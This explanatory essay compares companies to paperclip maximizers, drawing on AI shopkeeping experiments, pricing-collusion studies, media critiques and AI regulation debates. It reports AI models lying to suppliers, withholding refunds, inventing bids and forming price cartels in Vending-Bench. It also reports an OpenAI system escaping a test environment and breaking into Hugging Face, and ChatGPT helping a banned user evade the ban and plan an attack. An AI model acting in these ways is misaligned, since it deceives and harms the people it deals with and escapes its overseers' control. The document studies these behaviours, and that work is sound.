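Competition alone would probably not dispossess the owners quickly. Alexander imagined a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity that answers to nobody and holds 0.1% of the world's money. Suppose the charity earns 10% a year and reinvests all of it, while human owners earn the same but spend a fifth of their gains, so their capital grows by 8%. The charity would need about 376 years to match their wealth. People would lose control sooner only if they gave their property away, lost it to fraud or war, or entrusted it to AI systems that didn't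 serve them.

The argument therefore depends more on misalignment than it first appears to. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* grants that AI might end up somewhat misaligned, so that it doesn't plot against people but isn't reliably honest with them either. Companies might then sell assistants that flatter users and play down distant risks, and customers might prefer them. The post also doubts that this would last, because people would have years to put millions of fast AI researchers to work on the problem. Much then depends on how AI systems behave when people give them a business to run.

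### A shop in Anthropic's office

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). They told Claude that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claude searched for suppliers, set prices and chatted with customers, most of whom worked for Anthropic.

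Claude was bad at making a profit. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, but Claude only said it would keep the request in mind. When someone asked as a joke for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, Claude began to stock metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Employees persuaded it to give them discount codes and free snacks. The shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

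Developers train chatbots like Claude to help whoever is talking to them. In the shop, that person was usually a customer who wanted a discount, so the training worked against the instruction to make a profit.

Anthropic later switched to newer models, made the shopkeeper check its costs before quoting a price, and added a second AI as chief executive. The shop largely stopped losing money, though the chief executive contributed little to this. It approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The *Wall Street Journal* ran a similar shop in its newsroom, also with an AI chief executive. According to Futurism, the shop's purchases included a PlayStation, wine and a live fish. Reporters talked it into giving away most of its stock, and it lost more than $1,000.

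Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses, including AI-run stores and cafes. Its chief executive, Lukas Petersson, said that after six months the office machine was doing so well that it had become a bit boring. Distill Intelligence reports that an agent called Mona had sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor, somewhat under $5,000, and lost money on one event to get publicity.

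### Instructions to do whatever it takes

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the business, *Vending-Bench* (2025), which it designed to test whether a model could keep doing an easy job for a long time. Early models often couldn't. One Claude model became so confused that it tried to report the machine's $2 daily fee to the FBI. Newer models seldom lose track like this, so the test now shows more about how they make money.

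In the current version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs the machine for a simulated year, dealing with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. It starts with $500 and has instructions to "do whatever it takes" to make its final bank balance as large as possible, a goal very close to a paperclip maximizer's. Its score is its average final balance over five runs.

In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $8,017, 46% more than the previous record. Inc. reports that it also lied to suppliers and customers. It offered one customer a $3.50 refund, then decided to keep the money. According to Claude World, the model listed "refund avoidance" among its successes in its review of the year and said this had saved hundreds of dollars. It falsely told one supplier that it bought more than 500 items a month exclusively from them, and got a 40% discount.

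Andon Labs attributed most of that profit to the model's skill at negotiating, setting prices and finding good suppliers rather than to dishonesty, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*. Still, keeping the refunds made sense for a model whose only goal was to increase its balance. Its simulated customers couldn't sue, whereas DuPont's executives had to consider the risk of a lawsuit.

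Later results are mixed on whether honest models earn less. Blockchain News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* relays a post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company's model had won with clean tactics while Anthropic's lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Altman had a stake in the comparison, but he was citing Andon Labs' results. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the next Claude model fixed prices less often than earlier ones, stopped the other bad practices and earned less.

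Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, also did worse than its predecessors but returned to some of their behavior. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes the model's plan to control a competitor's prices by supplying it with stock. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap of this size would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to collude.

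In July Claude Opus 5 set a new record of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It invented competing bids when negotiating with suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Unlike Opus 4.6, it didn't promise refunds and then fail to pay them. The Japanese site TechFeed points out that Anthropic had just reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both findings could be correct, because Anthropic used its own standard test situations, and a model that is honest in those may still lie when it is competing for money.

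The models may also have treated the simulation as a game, in which lying to an imaginary supplier is no worse than bluffing at poker. Petersson replies that nobody has shown that AI models can tell a simulation from a real business as reliably as people can. The shops in real offices are some evidence that models don't behave this way in real businesses, since the usual complaint about the shops was that they were too generous. But they used older models and milder instructions, and their customers enjoyed tricking them.

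### Cartels

In the Arena, a multiplayer version of Vending-Bench, several models run vending machines in the same place and can email one another. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a contest between Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

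A seller that expects to meet the same rivals for a year has a good reason to keep prices high. Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest. If all three machines charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and earns $19.50. If Sol drops to $2.14, it sells all 90 and earns $57.60. But if the others then cut their prices until all three charge $1.60, each machine earns only $3 a day. Compared with keeping the agreement, Sol gains $38.10 on the first day and then loses $16.50 a day, so three days of price war wipe out the gain.

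According to TechFeed, Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and didn't mention it for a week, while both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut its prices.

Models can also keep prices high without agreeing to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The agents saw past prices and sales but couldn't communicate, and nobody suggested that they collude. They soon charged more than competing sellers normally would.

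Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on prices. Both versions told the agent to maximize long-run profit. One added that it shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability, and the other added that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices were clearly higher with the first version, and the agents' written plans showed more concern about starting a price war. A shop owner who used the first version might not know she had joined something like a cartel.

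Similar behaviour appears in much simpler programs. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which programs that learned to set prices by trial and error settled on prices above the competitive level. In other experiments it reviews, language models with a memory of earlier rounds divided up a market by specializing in different products. Competition law in most countries punishes agreements between competitors, but there was no agreement in these experiments.

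These results complicate Critch's story of the production web, in which competition is so fierce that no company can afford to put people first. If AI systems are good at avoiding competition, companies may have more money to spare than he assumes, at their customers' expense.

### Training a model to sell

A model can also acquire a commercial goal through training instead of instructions. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. (The title comes from an essay by Alexander, who uses the god Moloch as a symbol of destructive competition.) The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another AI model simulated 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each message.

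El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. In a variant called text feedback, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout. Afterwards, GPT-4o checked messages about new products, candidates and stories for several kinds of harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem, before and after training with text feedback.

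| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

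Nine of the ten rates rose. The deceptions were mostly minor. For example, a pitch for a watch case said it was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A post about a bombing in Pakistan said 80 people had died, when the article said at least 78.

The paper's summary makes the results sound more dramatic than the table does. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. The 14% is the relative increase in Llama's rate of misleading pitches, which rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more in every thousand. The 6.3% means that the trained model won about 56% of its contests with the untrained one. That result comes from the simpler kind of training, under which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%.

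Deception also didn't always rise with success. Under the simpler training, Qwen's sales pitches became over 50% more likely to misrepresent the product but won hardly any more contests. Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell by more than a quarter. The simulated audience therefore can't have rewarded falsehood in every case, and some of the increase in deception may be a side effect of the training.

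When El and Zou showed human participants pairs of Llama's product descriptions, the participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. A company that trained its model this way would probably sell more, and it might never notice the three extra misleading pitches in a thousand.

### Whether today's AI is a paperclip maximizer

Salib and Goldstein, who proposed property rights for AI, argue in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that language models are not maximizers of any kind. They say that language models learn by imitating human writing, so their goals tend to be roughly human. The classic arguments instead treat an AI's goal as if it were drawn at random from all possible goals, most of which leave no room for people. They find it hard to imagine Claude getting some paperclips for a user and then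 consuming the world to keep recounting them.

Salib and Goldstein worry more about the next stage of training. Developers now add reinforcement learning, rewarding models for correct answers to problems that a computer can check. This resembles the way DeepMind trained AlphaZero, which plays board games in a style that experts find alien. A model's goals may drift further from human ones as it learns more from rewards and less from imitation. They add that even a human-like AI could be dangerous, because people fight one another over scarce resources and might fight an AI for the same reason.

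Opus 4.6's behaviour in Vending-Bench fits the imitation explanation fairly well. It flattered suppliers, fixed prices and withheld refunds, as human traders have for centuries. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about ruthless business owners, so it can act like one when the instructions call for it. Nothing in the published results suggests that it kept pursuing money after the simulated year ended.

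Bostrom's paperclip maximizer has a built-in goal and resists changes to it, whereas Claude can run a vending machine in one conversation and write a wedding speech in the next. But a company can give a model the same instructions every day for years, along with a bank account and the power to sign contracts. With those instructions, the company and the model together could pursue a single goal more steadily than the model would alone, or than a human manager, who gets tired and has other interests.

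An AI's instructions and training can conflict. Claude was instructed to make a profit in Anthropic's shop, but its training to be helpful lost the shop money. In El and Zou's experiment, models were told to be truthful, but training them to please an audience made most kinds of falsehood more common. A company therefore can't rely on telling an AI sales agent to be honest, especially if it also trains the agent on its sales figures.

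A company also doesn't have to choose the single goal that Andon Labs chose for its test. It could tell the agent to obey the law, pay every refund it owes and stop negotiating once a price is good enough. Whether companies will do this depends partly on the cost. Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models but earned less, which would put its owner at a disadvantage against a less scrupulous rival. However, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 without lying to anyone.

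## Whether the comparison draws attention away from AI or from companies

If a company tells an AI agent to do whatever it takes to make money and the agent cheats people, one observer may blame the company and another may blame the agent. Both can cite the comparison between companies and paperclip maximizers, and each may accuse the other of distracting the public from the real danger.

### Two accusations

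On Arbital, Yudkowsky says that people who use the comparison to call corporations "the real danger" are derailing the discussion, unless they have shown that superintelligence is harmless or sufficiently unlikely. He also rejects the argument that superintelligence can't be more dangerous than companies because companies are a precedent for it. He calls such disputes "reference class tennis", in which one side classes superintelligence with large organizations, another classes it with invasive species, and each treats its classification as proof.

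The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx (2026) makes the opposite accusation in *The media has the AI threat all wrong*. He says stories about machines killing everyone make AI products look more capable than they are and distract regulators from the harm those products already do.

Marx's main example is a mass shooting in February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account over violent conversations, but its leaders decided not to tell the authorities. According to a *Mother Jones* report that Marx cites, the killer opened a second account, and ChatGPT gave advice on avoiding another ban and helped plan the attack. The province and many of the victims' families are suing OpenAI.

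This example supports both sides. People at OpenAI decided not to report the killer. The chatbot also reportedly helped a user get around its developer's ban, which is the kind of failure that alignment researchers study.

### What an accuser would have to show

Companies and AI could both be dangerous, so anyone who says that companies are the real danger needs a reason to think either that the danger from AI is small or that worrying about AI leaves too little attention for companies.

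The danger from AI is small only if it is very improbable. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, or 64 years of road accidents at the rate Stross quoted. Even one chance in 10,000 equals about eight months of them. But anyone can invent a catastrophe and give it one chance in 10,000, so people who fear AI need evidence for their numbers too. Some of those numbers are high. Leigh Phillips reports in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, sees a more than 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade.

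Whether someone is derailing a discussion also depends on its topic. A speech about oil companies might well be a distraction at an AI safety conference, but a shareholder who calls an oil company a paperclip maximizer at its annual meeting is on topic. People who worry about extinction can also change the subject. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who admitted in 2022 that some people in long-term AI policy do "ignore, minimize, or just not consider" immediate problems.

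### Experiments on attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about what AI does now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024:

- 3,000 Americans in February
- 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May
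- 4,800 Americans in June

In each experiment, one group read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a short opening text. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between the groups' readings. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much impact they would have.

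The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
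| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If fear of extinction crowded out other worries, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative, but five of the six are positive. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in May, narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), and the larger experiment in June didn't reproduce it. People in every group in June also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

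*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

Her caution is justified, because the participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, while the coverage that Paris Marx complains about lasted for weeks. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

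In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues looked for signs that talk of extinction causes distraction in politics and business. Critics say that such talk attracts investment and lets technology executives dominate the debate. Swoboda and colleagues reply that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that executives in rich industries usually dominate policy debates. Tobacco and energy executives did so while playing down the risks of their products.

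They also point out that in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on present problems, such as deepfakes, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. This is some evidence that politicians hadn't forgotten present harms, but it doesn't show how many more bills they might have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. The seven authors concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data may improve fairness a lot without helping to prevent an AI takeover. One of the seven works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

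Yudkowsky's accusation would require the reverse effect, in which reading about immediate harms makes people less worried about extinction. Nobody seems to have published a test of this. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about immediate harms, but their article doesn't report whether that group's worry about extinction fell. Nobody seems to have tested whether calling companies paperclip maximizers makes readers less afraid of AI, either.

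The closest evidence suggests that worry about present harms can increase concern about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages described immediate harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. But the study didn't test whether one concern draws attention away from another, and the researchers came from campaigning and policy organizations that wanted to know which messages work.

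Experts don't agree on which AI risk is most worrying. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts each chose, from 24 AI risks, the three that worried them most for the years up to 2030. About 23.5% chose the centralization of power and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities in AI systems. No more than 27% chose any one risk.

### From dismissing the warnings to explaining them

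In 2017 Chiang compared companies to the kind of AI people fear, and used the comparison to tell readers not to worry about such an AI. Several later writers make the same comparison but accept that such an AI may be dangerous.

Lovely's article was the cover story of *Jacobin*, an American socialist magazine, in January 2024. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, a summary for his newsletter Obsolete, he says he isn't reassured when left-wing friends tell him capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence. He thinks that the more capable an agent is and the more ruthlessly it pursues a reward, the more extreme the results will be.

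Lovely also explains how the two dangers could combine. He thinks that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, so unplugging it, as people often suggest, would be harder than unplugging the New York Stock Exchange. Its owners might resist switching it off, so unlike Bostrom's machine, it might not have to resist by itself. It could stay on for as long as it was profitable, even if it had no wish to survive.

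In February 2026, the technology and culture writer Nicholas Carr published the essay *Is AI the Paperclip?* on his site New Cartographies. Carr (2026) reads Bostrom's thought experiment as a fable: "It's not really about AIs making paperclips. It's about people making AIs." In his view, people are the maximizers, and they are using up the world's resources to improve AI. Lovely quotes a remark that fits this reading, in which Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, thought it likely that solar panels and data centres would cover the entire surface of the Earth.

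Carr's fable, about people who can't stop building AI, describes their spending better than their motives. Investors pay for data centres because they expect a return, and most would stop if they no longer expected one, so AI is an instrumental goal for them. The fable also leaves open what the AI will do once they have built it.

The sociologist Nick Couldry goes furthest in accepting the warnings. In *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (Jacobin, November 2026), he says that the recent fears "were not hype". He relies on a September essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, which warns that AI may soon take over its own improvement and that people may then lose control of its direction. The essay also warns that developers are losing a way to check on their existing models, because the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers,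 has become a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

Couldry thinks these are reasons to stop development. Pachocki proposed only to pace it, because he regards self-improvement as "the only way to remain at the AI frontier". Couldry calls this reasoning a symptom and capitalism the disease. He argues that a conflict with human life is inevitable when people develop very powerful computers almost entirely for economic ends.

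Yudkowsky couldn't accuse Couldry of derailing, since Couldry agrees that the machines are dangerous and explains why companies build them anyway. But profit explains why companies hurry better than it explains why the models are hard to control. A public laboratory would also struggle to control a model whose reasoning it couldn't read, though it might take more time. The word "inevitable" is also too strong, since, as Couldry himself mentions, OpenAI withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, about three weeks after Pachocki's essay.

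### The warnings as a sales pitch

Other critics of AI companies reject the warnings about rogue AI. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), Paris Marx says that such stories impress investors, and that the companies are the greater threat because they harm the environment.

Atal Ahmadzai (2026), in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, adds that such tales protect companies from blame. In July 2026 an OpenAI system escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ahmadzai says that AI companies emphasized how independently the system had acted and neglected human failures, such as flawed protocols and unchecked competition. He compares this with legal personhood, which he says also shielded the East India Company and later corporations from blame.

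Calling a machine an agent doesn't have to excuse its owner. An employer is often liable for what its employees do at work, even though they are agents too. Still, Ahmadzai's complaint also applies to "slow AI". Describing DuPont as a machine that pursued profit makes it easy to forget the executives who chose to double production. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that protesters who attack "AI" as if it were a single agent unintentionally add to the companies' hype and power, because the word has no clear meaning. The same criticism could apply to attacks on "capitalism", a word that is hardly more precise.

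Yudkowsky demands an argument that the danger isn't real, and Richard Seymour tries to give one in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He accepts that people like Hubinger are sincere, but argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. Researchers may talk about a model's "goals" because this helps predict its output, but he thinks they are wrong to treat such goals as real causes that could produce further goals, such as self-preservation.

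Seymour's argument may show that a model doesn't want anything, but it doesn't rule out instrumental convergence, which doesn't require an inner wish. A chess program has no inner wish to win, yet it protects its king and takes its opponent's queen because it searches for moves that improve its position, and these often do.

Wittekindt (2026), in *Is AI going to kill us all?*, argues instead that the danger is improbable. Writing on a Marxist site, he says that self-improving AI is impossible with today's technology, that models' abilities come from the human knowledge in their training data, and that bottlenecks limit how fast they can advance. He is right that the forecasts of imminent extinction depend heavily on self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation set off much of the debate, has said that current models pose no risk of extinction. However, developers now also use reinforcement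 learning, so progress no longer depends only on finding more human writing. A bottleneck may also delay self-improvement without preventing it.

Phillips answers his fellow socialists with the story of the boy who cried wolf. He grants that technology companies have oversold things before and that earlier predictions of doom did not come true. But in the story the wolf eventually comes, and the villagers ignore the alarm because the earlier ones were false.

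### Competition among AI developers

Critics who accept that AI is dangerous and many of the people building it agree that competition makes the danger worse. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, warns of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees completely but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

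The paper mill in Stross's argument could ignore the river because other people drank from it. An AI developer can't ignore human extinction in the same way, but competition could still lead it to take the risk. In a simple model, two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or hurry. The chance of disaster is 2% if both are careful, 6% if only one hurries, and 10% if both hurry. If there is no disaster, each has an even chance of winning, unless only one hurried, in which case that one wins 90% of the time. The table shows one developer's expected gain, assuming a disaster means only that nobody gets the prize.

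| | The other is careful | The other hurries |
|---|---|---|
| This developer is careful | 49 | 9.4 |
| This developer hurries | 84.6 | 45 |

Each developer does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry. Each ends up with 45 instead of 49, and disaster is five times as likely.

If a disaster would also harm the developer, being careful is the better choice only when that harm is more than about nine times as large as the value of the prize. Most people would consider human extinction worse than that. A developer that believes in the danger may race anyway because it thinks its rival would be more reckless with the finished technology, and every developer can believe this about the others. As Seymour describes it, the risk becomes the justification, since conscientious people feel they must build the machine before worse people do.

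In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman found, using a more general model, that extra competitors can increase the danger. Better information about rivals' progress can also increase it, because a developer that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to take risks.

Races can happen without a profit motive. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons, even though the Soviet Union had no shareholders. Amodei argues for building AI partly because he fears that authoritarian governments would otherwise get it first. Removing the profit motive would therefore weaken the race between companies but leave the race between countries in place.

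### Who should slow AI down, and how

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes principles for a law on the most advanced AI. The law would require developers to assess risks, submit to outside tests and give independent evaluators much the same access as employees. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

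David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. In September he had told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would leave safety to the developers and rely on product liability instead of official approval. Sacks also told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. In the model above, a developer's expected gain falls from 45 to 9.4 if it slows down while its rival hurries.

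Some of Amodei's proposals could keep out new competitors. Suppose an outside audit costs $20 million. This is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion a year, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. A law could avoid the problem by exempting small developers or charging them less. The waiting period is harder to explain as a leading company's self-interest. If a stronger model would speed up the leader's research, the wait stops it from turning a small lead into a large one.

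The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes a different complaint: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." Competitors who agree to slow down may indeed break antitrust law, and they could use the same meetings to fix prices. This is a good reason for the government to set the pace, as it would under Amodei's November plan, because developers that obey a law don't need an agreement with one another. Who writes the law then matters a great deal. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump foolish for saying that no regulation is necessary, but he doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

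Some people would go further than Amodei. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI research until the country has strict safety rules. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues that private companies shouldn't have so much power over the future, whether or not extinction is likely.

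Others want to change the economy but not the pace of AI. In *Separating AI’s Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems* (2026), Nathan Sanders and Schneier want stronger antitrust enforcement, higher taxes on profits and a legal duty for companies to serve people other than their majority shareholders as well. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) proposes purpose trusts, which would own AI and run it for public purposes instead of profit.

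The table compares how these policies would affect the two dangers.

| Policy | Supporters | Harm by companies | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | Nathan Sanders and Schneier | Limits market power | May add competitors to the race |
| Social ownership | Jacobin | Reduces the pressure for profit | Helps if the new owners don't race one another |
| Liability | Sacks | Makes careless developers pay | Weak if the damage exceeds a developer's assets |
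| Outside testing | Amodei | Can reveal harm that a company hides | Can reveal dangerous behaviour early |
| Limits on training | Amodei, Bernie Sanders, Casar | Little effect on products already in use | Gives safety research time to catch up |

Outside testing has the most to offer both sides. An evaluator with an employee's access at DuPont in 1984 could have learned about the chemical in the water supply years before the neighbours did. An evaluator with the same access at an AI developer could find out that a model had escaped from a test, or that managers had ignored staff who were worried about a violent user. Evaluators would need legal protection and a duty to report what they found, because otherwise a company could tell them to keep quiet.

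People who agree on little else also support liability. Sacks prefers it to an approval regime, and Ahmadzai wants companies to be held responsible for what their systems do. The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge will test how far existing law allows companies to be held liable.

The sharpest disagreement is about how fast AI should improve. Nathan Sanders and Schneier say the goal should be to steer AI's improvement away from concentrating power and toward public benefit, rather than to slow it. This makes sense if the main problem is who owns AI and who gains from it, because faster improvement could then produce more to share. But sharing the profits more fairly won't make AI safe if developers can't yet control what they are building.
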